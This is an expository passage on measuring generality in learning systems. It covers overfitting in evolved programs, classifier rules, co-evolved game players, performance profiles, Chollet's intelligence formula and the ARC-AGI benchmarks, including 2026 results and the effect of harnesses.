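A long program has room for special cases. *Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs* (Rosin, 2019) describes programs that accumulate instructions of the form "if the input is X, output Y", which raise the score on the training cases but are useless for any other input. Rosin's method improves one program at a time by small random changes, so it isn't genetic programming, but it has the same risk. Once a program passes all the training cases, the method keeps looking for shorter programs that also pass.

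On the 18 problems the method solved, an average of 79.9% of all programs that passed the training cases also passed every new case. The figure was 84.3% for the final, simplified program of each run, and 100% for runs that reached the shortest length found for their problem. The 100% is impressive, but for some problems it is based on few programs, because only one or two runs produced a program that worked on the new cases.

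The evidence on length is otherwise mixed. Rosca (1996), in *Generality Versus Size in Genetic Programming*, found that the size of evolved Pac-Man players was related to how general they were. Panait and Luke cite another study in which a preference for small programs made the results less robust. Dabhi and Chaudhary (2012), in *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions*, report evidence that growth in program size and overfitting are independent, so reducing one need not reduce the other. That is plausible, because evolved programs often contain instructions that have no effect, and deleting these shortens a program without changing its answers. Shortening a program can improve its results on new data only if it removes special cases.

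Yuan and Banzhaf tested how often evolved programs work on new examples. They generated 200 list-manipulation tasks, each from a hidden program, and gave six search methods 100 examples per task. If a method found a program that passed all 100, they tested that program on 100 new examples. Their own method, iterative improvement, evolves small edits to one current program.

| Method | Passed the training examples | Also passed 100 new ones | Share |
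|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative improvement, beam search | 141 | 133 | 94% |
| Iterative improvement, genetic search | 136 | 122 | 90% |
| Hill climbing | 80 | 68 | 85% |
| Genetic programming | 65 | 57 | 88% |
| Simulated annealing | 62 | 51 | 82% |
| Metropolis–Hastings sampling | 24 | 23 | 96% |

The shares in the last column are hard to compare because each method solved a different set of tasks. Metropolis–Hastings sampling has the highest share but solved only 24 tasks, and Yuan and Banzhaf think these were the easier ones, where overfitting is less likely. Genetic programming found a program that worked on the new examples for 57 of the 200 tasks, or 28.5%. A program that passes all 100 new examples may still fail on other inputs. One that fails on 3% of all inputs has about a 5% chance of passing 100 random ones.

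Rosin made some of the new cases much larger than the training cases. In one problem, the programs trained on lists of up to 201 numbers and then had to sort lists of up to 100,001 numbers within a time limit. None met the original limit, which allows about 3.3 million loop steps for the longest lists. With a limit of about 215 million steps, the shortest program sorted every test list. That program was comb sort, a known method that first compares numbers far apart in the list. Rosin points out that comb sort is slow on some specially constructed lists, which are unlikely to appear among random test lists.

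### Rules that are too general

In learning classifier systems, another branch of evolutionary computation, "general" has a different meaning. These systems evolve a set of if-then rules, and a rule's generality is the share of situations it matches. The most widely studied is XCS, which Stewart Wilson introduced in 1995. A typical rule has a condition such as 001### and an action such as "answer 1". The sign # matches either 0 or 1, so each # doubles the number of situations the rule matches.

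A smaller multiplexer, for example, has six bits, so there are 64 possible situations. The first two bits select which of the other four is the right answer. The table shows four rules that all give the answer 1.

| Condition | Situations matched | Share of all situations | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0011## | 4 | 6.25% | 100% |
| 001### | 8 | 12.5% | 100% |
| 0#1### | 16 | 25% | 75% |
| ###### | 64 | 100% | 50% |

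The rule 001### is as general as a rule can be here without making mistakes. The rule 0#1### matches either value of the second bit, even though that bit affects which bit is the right answer. Researchers call such a rule over-general.

Over-general rules were a serious problem in earlier systems, which favoured rules with a high average reward. Suppose an action earns 1,000 points in one situation but nothing in another, where the best action earns 300. An over-general rule that uses the first action in both situations might average 500 points, so these systems would favour it over a rule that correctly earns 300 in the second situation. XCS instead favours rules whose reward is easy to predict. The correct rule always earns 300, while the over-general rule's reward is always 500 points away from its average. Among the accurate rules, those that match more situations get more chances to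 reproduce, so XCS tends to end up with rules that are as general as accuracy allows.

In the difficulty-based account, a system can't be too general, because failures on easy tasks count against its generality. A rule's generality, however, depends only on how many situations it applies to, even if its answers there are wrong.

### Players whose opponents also evolve

Expert opponents aren't always available for testing a game player. Researchers can instead let the players in a population compete with each other, so that the opponents improve along with the players. Reynolds evolved players of tag this way. A player's score was the share of time it spent not being "it", averaged over 24 games against six opponents from the current population.

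Such scores are only relative. A player that scores 50% is about as good as the rest of its population, but the whole population may be terrible. Early in one of Reynolds's runs, players that never turned did well at escaping because few of the others could chase. Clumsy pursuers survived by catching players that wandered aimlessly.

Reynolds saw an advantage in changing opponents, since players can't overfit to one fixed expert. But they can still specialise in beating each other. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that always chooses paper gets a perfect score in a population that always chooses rock. Once paper has taken over, scissors does best, and then rock again. Each new strategy beats the one it replaces, but the population makes no overall progress.

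### Average performance against all strategies

In 2008, Chong, Tiño and Yao, in *Measuring Generalization Performance in Co-evolutionary Learning*, proposed a measure that doesn't depend on the current population. A player's generalisation performance is its average result against all possible strategies. Other researchers call it expected utility. If there are M strategies and G_i(j) is the result of strategy i against strategy j, it is

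G_i = (1/M) Σ G_i(j).

Chong and colleagues apply this to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 4 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. In their version, a strategy consists of a first move and a reply to every combination of the two players' previous moves.

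With two possible moves there are only 32 such strategies. With three levels of cooperation there are 59,049, and with four there are about 17 billion. Beyond very small games, nobody can play against them all, so Chong and colleagues estimate the average from N random opponents. Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest possible results. The chance that the estimate is wrong by at least ε is then limited by

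P(|estimate − G_i| ≥ ε) ≤ R² / (4Nε²).

This follows from Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the chance of such an error by the variance of a single result divided by Nε². That variance is at most R²/4, which occurs when half the results are at the top of the range and half at the bottom.

Suppose that a player meets 10,000 random opponents and we want the estimate's error to be at most 5% of the range. The probability of a larger error is at most 1/(4 × 10,000 × 0.05²), or 0.01. This bound doesn't depend on the number of possible strategies, so 10,000 opponents are enough whether there are 59,049 strategies or 17 billion.

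The bound is very conservative. Since the opponents are independent and the results have a limited range, Hoeffding's inequality also applies and gives the same guarantee with only about 1,060 opponents. Chong and colleagues also derive a tighter bound by estimating the variance from a second sample of opponents. In their experiments with three levels of cooperation, where they could calculate the true averages, the errors were smaller than the basic bound allows.

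The average also depends on what counts as a good result. Chong and colleagues consider both the share of games won and the average number of points, which can rank players differently. Suppose half the opponents always cooperate, and the other half cooperate in the first round and then copy the other player's last move. A player that always defects beats them all, but after the first round it gets only 1 point per round against the copiers. In games of 150 rounds, its average across the whole group is about 3 points per round. A player that uses the copiers' strategy wins no games against this group, but gets 4 points in every round.

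A harder problem is that most strategies may be poor or mediocre, in which case a high average against random opponents mainly shows that a player can beat weak ones. Chong and colleagues therefore also ran large searches to collect a varied set of strong opponents, and the evolved players had lower averages against these than against random ones. The two averages still show little about how a player does against opponents of intermediate strength.

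### The performance profile

In *The Performance Profile*, Jaśkowski, Liskowski and colleagues (2016) break down a player's average result by the difficulty of its opponents. They define an opponent's difficulty as its average result against random players, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. An opponent that beats random players 80% of the time and never draws has a difficulty of 0.8. A player's performance profile gives its average result against opponents at each level of difficulty. In practice, they divide the difficulty scale from 0 to 1 into 100 equal steps.

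The main practical difficulty is finding enough opponents at both ends of the scale. In the board game Othello, random sampling produced enough opponents only for difficulties between 0.17 and 0.78. Jaśkowski and colleagues therefore evolved very strong and very weak opponents. After a few days on 60 processor cores, they had 91,727 opponents with difficulties from 0.03 to 0.97. Evolution might favour certain types of opponent, so they compared the profiles from evolved and random opponents at difficulties where both were available. The profiles differed by at most about 0.015 in Othello and 0.04 in the prisoner's dilemma.

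They used the profiles to compare five ways of evolving players, running each method 120 times per game. The simplest method evaluates players only against random opponents. In one-population co-evolution, the players compete with each other, and in two-population co-evolution, the opponents evolve in a separate population. The other two methods replace half of the co-evolved opponents with random ones. Apart from the tournament scores, the figures in the table are average results against random opponents.

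| Opponents during evolution | Prisoner's dilemma | Othello | Othello tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random only | 0.968 | 0.862 | 47.4% |
| One population | 0.926 | 0.800 | 49.7% |
| One population and random | 0.983 | 0.837 | 53.1% |
| Two populations | 0.909 | 0.796 | 48.7% |
| Two populations and random | 0.956 | 0.866 | 51.0% |

In a version of the prisoner's dilemma with nine levels of cooperation, players evolved only against random opponents averaged 0.968, not significantly different from the 0.956 for players from two-population co-evolution with random opponents. But the first group did better against weak opponents and much worse against strong ones. Above a difficulty of 0.9, they did worse even than players from two-population co-evolution without random opponents, who had the lowest average of all. Against the hardest opponents, they were 0.17 to 0.26 behind players from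 the other four methods.

In Othello, the two methods with the best averages, 0.866 and 0.862, produced the players that did worst against the strongest opponents. Players from the two methods with the lowest averages did significantly better against those opponents. The strong opponents hardly affect the averages because they rarely appear in a random sample.

This is less surprising if we think of the random opponents as a source of data. Players that evolved only against them were trained and tested on the same source, so we would expect a high average. The strongest opponents come from a different source, and machine-learning researchers call this change distribution shift.

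Jaśkowski and colleagues also held an Othello tournament between the methods, in which each player met every player from the other methods. The players that had evolved only against random opponents came last, despite having the second-best average. They lost to three of the other teams and drew with the fourth. The method with the best average came second. It does poorly only against opponents stronger than the teams in the tournament, which had average results of about 0.80 to 0.87.

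Profiles don't always fall as the opponents get stronger. A well-known hand-designed Othello player averages only 0.787, but it does better against opponents with difficulties of 0.9 to 0.96 than against those between 0.8 and 0.9. Jaśkowski and colleagues suggest that evolution may have come across similar players and discarded them because their averages were too low. In the prisoner's dilemma, all five methods did slightly better at difficulties from 0.98 to 0.99 than at the step below, and this remains unexplained.

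### The profile as an agent characteristic curve

A performance profile is an agent characteristic curve, the plot of success against difficulty on which the difficulty-based account is built. Here the tasks are opponents, and their difficulty is extrinsic because it is measured by how random players fare against them. The only substantive difference from the standard curve is that a draw counts as half a success.

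The formulas for capability and spread therefore apply to profiles too. Jaśkowski and colleagues compare whole curves without calculating either number. An invented example, which divides the difficulty scale into three equal parts, shows what the two numbers would add.

| | Share of random opponents | Player X | Player Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result against weak opponents | 5% | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Result against middling opponents | 90% | 0.90 | 0.85 |
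| Result against strong opponents | 5% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Expected utility | – | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Capability C | – | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Spread S | – | 0.18 | 0.32 |

X has the higher expected utility because nearly all random opponents are middling, but Y has the higher capability because capability weights each part of the scale equally. Y does somewhat worse than X against weak opponents but better by a larger margin against strong ones. X is more general because its results are closer to winning every game up to some level and losing every game beyond it.

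The scale depends on the random players used to build it. Jaśkowski and colleagues warn that players with a more powerful way of representing positions might beat almost every random opponent. These opponents might then be too weak to reveal any differences between such players.

### Recent work on evolved programs

Work on evolved programs now routinely separates training cases from test cases. *Recent Developments in Program Synthesis with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sobania, Schweim and Rothlauf, 2021) reviewed 54 studies that used a 2015 benchmark of 29 beginners' programming problems. The benchmark specifies both sets of cases, which include unusual ones. Researchers report how often a run finds a program that gets every case right. By May 2021, studies had reported successes on all but three of the problems.

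This standard is strict, since a program can't make up for a failure on one case with successes on others. It still doesn't give a curve, because a program that fails only the hardest case counts as a failure, just like one that fails nearly everything. Success rates also vary greatly with the method. Rosin compares the best published results of two genetic programming systems, PushGP and G3P. When the task was to check whether one list is the reverse of another, all 100 PushGP runs succeeded but only one G3P run did. When the task was to add two lists element by element, PushGP succeeded in 11 runs and G3P in 85.

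Researchers have also changed how selection uses the training cases. A popular method called lexicase selection puts the cases in random order, keeps only the programs that do best on the first case, then keeps the best of those on the next, and so on until one program is left or the cases run out. Suppose two programs pass the first three of four cases and a third program passes only the fourth. Selection by average score would nearly always discard the third program, but lexicase selection chooses it whenever the fourth case comes first, which is a quarter of the time. Its ability can then combine with those of the others in later generations.

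Klein and Spector (2008), in *Genetic Programming with Historically Assessed Hardness*, kept a total score but gave more points for cases that earlier programs had rarely solved. This also helps preserve rare abilities. But a program that solves one hard case can outscore one that solves several easy cases, so the reward doesn't favour generality in the difficulty-based sense until programs start to solve nearly every case.

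Since 2023, Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve have used language models to write new variations of programs, instead of cutting and pasting at random. They still select programs by their scores on chosen cases. When FunSearch evolved rules for packing items into bins, the researchers also tested the rules on larger packing problems than the search had used. In some of AlphaEvolve's mathematical work, the aim was a single record-breaking construction, so a program needed to succeed only on that case and could be as specialised as an ant that can follow only the Santa Fe trail.

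## Generality as the ability to learn new tasks from little experience

A program that AlphaEvolve writes may be useless outside one problem, but the search that produced it can be applied to many others. One could judge AlphaEvolve's generality by testing its programs or by examining the search. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argues for the second approach. He regards skill as a product of intelligence and therefore a poor measure of it, and defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". By this definition, a system with few skills today can score well if it could quickly learn a wide range of new ones.

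### How to buy skill

Chollet's main argument is that developers can give a program almost any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge or supplying enough data. Programmers built in knowledge when they wrote chess rules and strategy into early chess computers. With a vast number of recorded cases, a program can do well by looking up the most similar case and copying the answer.

OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, shows how far the second method can go. It beat the world champions in 2019 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, it won more than 99% of its games, but within days a few teams had found ways to beat it repeatedly. A person with a thousandth of its playing experience would probably have adjusted after a few such losses.

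A pocket calculator has no intelligence at all on this account because it never learns anything.

### Grades of generalisation

Chollet sorts systems by how different a new situation can be from what they have already met.

| Grade | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | situations with no uncertainty | a noughts-and-crosses program that checks every possible game |
| Local | new cases of a known task from a known source | telling cats from dogs in new photographs |
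| Broad | unforeseen situations across a wide category of related tasks | a robot that can make coffee in any kitchen |
| Extreme | entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | people |

Accuracy on held-out data measures local generalisation. Chollet uses "generality" to mean extreme generalisation across all the tasks that people can take on, which is the highest grade of generalisation in his account.

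A sorting program with a proof of correctness works on every list, but Chollet places it in the first grade, no generalisation, because nothing about the new lists is uncertain. The evolutionary search that found such a program from five lists did generalise, because nothing guaranteed that a program that sorted those five correctly would work on any others.

### New to the system or new to its developers

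Suppose a developer studies a hundred kinds of puzzle and writes a program with a routine for each. If the program gets a perfect score, the developer did the generalising, even though the program had never processed any of the puzzles before and so appears to generalise well.

Chollet therefore distinguishes two ways a situation can be new. System-centric generalisation requires only that the system hasn't encountered the situation before. The usual held-out test measures this, but doesn't account for knowledge the developers built in. Developer-aware generalisation requires that neither the system nor its developers have encountered the situation. Testing for this requires tasks that the developers couldn't see or predict, a stronger condition than keeping some cases out of the training data.

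### Priors, experience and generalisation difficulty

Chollet's formula measures what a learner achieves relative to what it was given. Its priors are the knowledge it has before training, and its experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. Generalisation difficulty is how far a good solution has to go beyond what the training cases require. The scope is the set of tasks over which the formula averages.

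All of these are measured in program length. Let S be the shortest program that reaches the required skill at a task, and H(S) its length in bits. H(S | X) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when it has X to work from. If X already contains the solution, H(S | X) is close to zero, and if X is irrelevant, it is about as long as H(S). With L₀ for the learner before training, its priors are

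P = (H(S) − H(S | L₀)) / H(S),

the share of the solution that the learner already has. If Lₜ is the learner at step t of its training and dₜ is the data it receives at that step, its experience is

E = Σ [H(S | Lₜ) − H(S | Lₜ, dₜ)] / H(S).

Each term in the sum is the amount of relevant information in the data that the learner does not yet have, so data that repeat what the learner already knows add nothing.

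For generalisation difficulty, let T be the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training cases. Then

GD = H(S | T, L₀) / H(S).

This is zero if T, together with what the learner knew at the start, is already enough to give the full solution.

Chollet illustrates the idea with points on a line. One training point, at −0.75, is labelled false, and another, at 0.15, is labelled true. One of the shortest rules that fit them is "true if x is above 0". A new point at −0.1 is true, so the rule fails. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, because −0.1 is 0.25 from the true point and 0.65 from the false one. Chollet concludes that a program must be longer to be prepared for the unexpected. The example shows that extra length can help, but the shorter rule would have been right if the new point had been false.

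For each task, the formula multiplies skill by generalisation difficulty and divides by priors plus experience. In slightly simplified notation, the whole of it is

I = average over tasks of [w · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E)].

θ is the required level of skill, and w is the value that the evaluator places on the task. C stands for a course of training that brings the learner to that level, and p(C) is its probability. The choice of tasks and of w is as open as the choice of weights in a measure of breadth.

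### Two learners with the same skill

Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 100 bits long. Two learners, Fast and Slow, each start with 20 of those bits, and a lesson contains the other 80. Fast absorbs the whole lesson in one showing, while Slow absorbs 20 bits per showing and needs four. Before each of its four showings, Slow lacks 80, 60, 40 and 20 bits respectively. The formula counts all the relevant information in each showing, including what Slow fails to absorb, so Slow's experience totals 200 bits. Suppose also that 40 bits of the solution go beyond both the learners' initial knowledge and the shortest program for the training cases. The table adds a third system, Prebuilt, whose developers built in the entire solution.

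| | Fast | Slow | Prebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priors P | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Experience E | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Generalisation difficulty GD | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| GD / (P + E) | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0 |

All three end up with the same skill, so they would score equally on a test of skill alone. Fast's priors and experience add up to 1, the lowest possible total here, because a learner that doesn't make lucky guesses has to get all 100 bits from priors or experience. Prebuilt scores zero because the task contains nothing new to it or its developers.

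Chollet's formula counts only information, though he mentions that it could also count computing time, energy or the risks a learner takes.

### The ARC puzzles

Chollet published a test with his definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. He designed it to control the terms of the formula rather than calculate them. Each puzzle comes with about three solved examples on average, which limits experience. To limit priors, the puzzles avoid language and facts about the world. They rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have from birth or acquire very early, such as the idea that objects persist and move as wholes, some counting and simple geometry. The puzzles have different rules, and Chollet kept 200 of the original 1,000 secret so that developers couldn't prepare for them.

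A puzzle consists of pairs of coloured grids, each with an input and an output. In one puzzle, a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. Here is the same rule on invented six-by-six grids, each with one red and one blue square.

1. In the first example, red is in row 1 and blue is in row 6 of the same column. In the output, red is in row 5. Several rules fit, including "move down four squares" and "move down until something is in the way".
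2. In the second example, red is in column 1 and blue is in column 5 of the same row. In the output, red is in column 4. Both downward rules are now wrong, but "move towards blue until they touch" fits both examples.
3. In the test grid, red is in row 6 and blue is in row 2 of the same column. No example has shown an upward move, but the rule still applies and puts red in row 3.
4. The solver draws the complete output grid, including its size, and gets credit only if every square is right.

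A program with one instruction for "blue is below" and another for "blue is to the right" would fit both examples but produce no answer for the test. In Chollet's terms, the puzzle has some generalisation difficulty because the solver must go beyond the two cases it was shown.

### From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2

People find these puzzles easy. Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on a yearly competition for ARC solvers. Computers were far behind for years. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) gives 55.5% as the best competition result of 2024. That December, a version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computation.

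ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with puzzles that combine several rules. Between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two solved it. The system that won the 2025 competition solved 24.03%. Commercial models, which don't have to run on the competition's limited hardware, did better but cost more. In December 2025, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests and the competition, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task. A system that Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro, which repeatedly refined its answers, scored 54% at $30 per task.

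A year later, scores on both tests were close to the maximum. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won that year's ARC-AGI-2 competition with 91.25%, and that four teams passed 85%.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of memory

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple games. ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap between frontier models* lists 135 games, with 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private. Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* explains that the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions. The player gets no rules or stated goal, so it has to act to find out what the game is about. The score compares the number of actions the player takes on each level with the number a person needs when playing for the first time,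 so a player can lose points by failing a level or by wasting moves.

ARC-AGI-3 is closer to Chollet's definition than the puzzles were, because its score depends directly on how much experience the player uses. ARC Prize lists these results for models released in the second half of 2026.

| Model | Month | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
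| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

At the launch in March, the best model had scored 0.51%. Some of the rise to 100% in eight months came from a change in what the models could remember during a game. A model plays through a harness, software that passes it each grid, carries out its moves and controls what it can remember between them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) blamed GPT-5.6's low score on the official harness. The model did much better once it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. In the official results, no leading model had got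 past the first level of one six-level game, but GPT-5.6 solved all six levels with the new settings.

ARC Prize now uses two harnesses. With the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other, a provider adapter, preserves the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. Faisal reports a similar gap for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% and 100%, and says Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score with the standard harness, 81.2%.

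It seems fair to let a model remember its own reasoning, since people who play the games remember theirs. The standard harness is still useful for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions. But the gap of about 30 points means that an ARC-AGI-3 score depends on the harness as well as the model.

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra's run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games. The standard run cost $26,098, or about $475 per game. Both are far above the $2.20 for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, but a game takes many moves and a puzzle needs only one answer. With the standard harness, more thinking made the test cheaper. At medium effort, the model scored 38.6%, and the run cost $48,090 because the model took more actions, each of which requires another call to it.

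ARC Prize also reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Within these games, it therefore learned from less experience than most people did. The model wrote down how each game worked as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves.

### A formula that can't be computed

The program lengths used to define P, E and GD have the same drawbacks as those in Legg and Hutter's formula. Nobody can calculate them exactly, and they depend on the programming language.

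Chollet's account offers a partial way round this. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar experience of tasks that nobody knew in advance, the one that ends up with more skill is the more intelligent. A tester can make that comparison without measuring any programs. It works well for small models trained from scratch. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a model that learns only from ARC puzzles, in an hour and a half on one graphics card. Vakde compares its score only with those of models that also train during the test, and suggests excluding language models and systems that use large amounts of artificial data from comparisons of how efficiently systems learn.

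The condition fails for the large models in the table. GPT-6.2 scores more than twice as high as Vakde's model on ARC-AGI-1, but it had learned from an enormous amount of text before it saw its first puzzle. That text counts as prior knowledge in the formula, and nobody knows how much of it is relevant to ARC. So we can say GPT-6.2 is much better at the puzzles, but not which model turns knowledge and experience into skill more efficiently. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when measuring people, since an adult brings decades of experience to a new game.

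The cost of a run doesn't show how much the model had learned beforehand, which Chollet's formula includes. It mostly reflects computation, which the formula leaves out, and a cheaper run may even come from a model with more training. In the notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, ARC Prize nevertheless plots scores against cost and treats cost as a measure of efficiency.

A different objection is that the formula measures the wrong thing. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, though it accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. The doubt is reasonable, but it matters less for generality, because predicting how a system will cope with unfamiliar tasks requires knowing how well it learns.

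### Practice on similar puzzles

Once the ARC format was public, anyone could write thousands of similar puzzles and train a model on them. In Chollet's terms, such training adds to the model's priors and reduces the generalisation difficulty of the test, so the same score becomes less impressive. Keeping the test puzzles private prevents a model from memorising their answers, as models did with other benchmarks, but a model can still be trained on similar puzzles.

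ARC Prize found signs of this in 2025. Developers usually give a language model the grids as numbers, each standing for a colour. According to *arc prize 2025 refinement loops drive ai reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of the foundation's analysis, models used the right colours without being told which number stood for which colour. They must have learned the code from ARC material in their training data. This doesn't show how much the familiarity raised their scores.

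The foundation has responded mainly by changing the test. The new format uses unfamiliar games, which makes old practice less useful, at least for a while. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the games, presents them as novel environments that need no language or outside knowledge. But companies can practise on games too. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 came out less than two months apart, and an outsider can't tell how much of the rise in scores between them came from better learning in general, from the adapter, or from training on similar games.

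Open systems make this easier to check. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that runs without internet access and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition. It tries short series of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. Its underlying model doesn't train on the test games, so anything the system learns about a game is in those files or in the model's input text. But Frieder trained one version of the model beforehand with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and that training counts as prior knowledge.

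The harness can also contain prior knowledge. Zeng and colleagues built one that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With this harness, Claude models scored about 99% on the public games and GPT-5.6 scored 95.35%, without any change to the models. Some of the strategy came from the harness, whose designers could look at those games, so the result shows what the models can do with good support but isn't a clean test of developer-aware generalisation.

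### One kind of test

Learning the rule behind some coloured squares is a small part of learning. Learning a language, a trade or how to look after a child takes much longer and depends on other people. Dhar and colleagues also objected that the models with the best ARC scores are often not the ones people prefer to use. Chollet himself acknowledged in 2019 that he had not measured how much generalisation his puzzles require or shown that success on them predicts success elsewhere, and he thought the collection might be too small and too uniform.

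The table supports this worry. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, solves 96.5% of ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% of ARC-AGI-2 but scores only 2.55% on the games. If the puzzles measured learning in general, we would expect a much higher score on the games. Poor memory between moves may explain part of the gap, as it did for GPT-5.6.

Even a correct answer to one puzzle can show less about a solver's ability than it seems to, because the solver has to apply its rule to only one or a few test grids. *PotARCin* (2026) therefore returns to ARC-AGI-1 to test whether a model that has inferred a rule can also use it in closely related problems.

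ARC Prize's best defence is that its tests are meant to reveal what AI still lacks. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and uses each test to measure the "residual gap" between current systems and that standard. If a system fails at something nearly everyone can learn, it is clearly short of the standard, though passing would close only the gap that the test measures. This is a sensible way to use a narrow test, provided that the system itself is responsible for the failure. In July 2026, GPT-5.6's score of 7.78% looked like a large gap in its ability to learn, but much of that gap turned out to come from the harness's limits on what the model could remember.

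The current games are nearly solved, and the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will test whether systems can invent new ideas as well as apply known ones.

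## Is difficulty a property of the task or of whoever attempts it?

For years, the ARC puzzles were easy for people but hard for computers, while a pocket calculator multiplies 7,382 by 4,916 as easily as it adds 7 and 5, though the multiplication is much harder for most people. If testers rank tasks by how hard they are for people, the computers that failed at ARC failed easy tasks, which counts against their generality in the difficulty-based sense. The same failures would not count against it if testers ranked tasks by how hard they are for computers, because the puzzles would then be among the hard tasks, which even a fully general system may fail.

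Some researchers want a difficulty scale based on the task alone, so that it is the same for a rat, a person and a language model. Others think difficulty is always relative to whoever attempts the task, so a scale has to specify who that is. In practice, testers have computed difficulty from the task, estimated it from the results of many test-takers, or measured the effort people need.

### The length and running time of a solution

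A well-known intrinsic measure comes from the computer scientist Leonid Levin. For a task whose solution is x, it is

Kt(x) = the smallest value of [length(p) + log₂ time(p)] over all programs p that produce x.

Length is measured in bits and time in computational steps. Suppose two programs can continue a series of letters correctly. One is 20 bits long and takes 1,024 steps, which gives 20 + 10 = 30. The other is 25 bits long but takes only 4 steps, which gives 25 + 2 = 27. If no other program does better, the difficulty is 27.

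A blind search that tries every program, giving more time to the shorter ones, needs roughly 2^Kt steps to reach the solution, so each extra unit of difficulty on this scale doubles the work. A computer can in principle calculate Kt, unlike the length of the shortest program with no time limit, though the search soon becomes too long to be practical.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used Kt to grade the difficulty of letter series that 48 people and 12 computer programs had attempted. Nothing about people went into the scale, but people did better on series with a lower Kt. The people's mean normalised generality was 0.45, where 0 would mean that difficulty made no difference. Two programs that look for arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some hard series of that type but failed on simple series of other types.

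One objection is that few solvers search blindly. A chess player who remembers an opening doesn't have to work it out. Difficulty for that player depends on the shortest program given what the player already knows, as in Chollet's formula for priors, so it differs from one solver to the next.

An intrinsic scale can also measure the wrong thing. In the odour span task, a rat has to tell a new smell from those it has already met, and the obvious measure of difficulty is the number of smells to remember. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues analysed results from ten rats tested with up to 72 smells. Most of the rats had nearly flat curves, with a mean normalised generality of only 0.28. The rats may not be very general at this task, or the number of smells may have little to do with what makes a trial hard for a rat, in which case the low score reflects a poor scale. The curves alone can't show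 which explanation is right.

### Two scales for the same flowers

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give the clearest demonstration that the choice of difficulty scale matters. They took the results of 419 programs that had to sort 150 irises into three species from the length and width of their petals and sepals. They then calculated capability and generality twice, using a different measure of difficulty each time.

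One measure of a flower's difficulty is neighbour disagreement, the share of the ten flowers with the most similar measurements that belong to a different species. A flower with seven such neighbours has a difficulty of 0.7. The other measure is tree depth, the number of questions it takes to classify the flower with a decision tree, which is a branching series of questions about the measurements.

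| | Neighbour disagreement | Tree depth |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between capability and normalised generality | −0.32 | 0.11 |
| Mean normalised generality | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Most capable program | neural network | linear discriminant |
| Most general program | decision tree combined with naive Bayes | support vector machine |

The programs' answers are the same in both columns. When difficulty is measured by neighbour disagreement, more capable programs tend to be less general, but when it is measured by tree depth, there is hardly any relation. Neither correlation is strong, and the results at the hard end probably depend on a few difficult flowers. Even so, using only one of these scales could have led someone to the wrong conclusion about whether greater capability means less generality.

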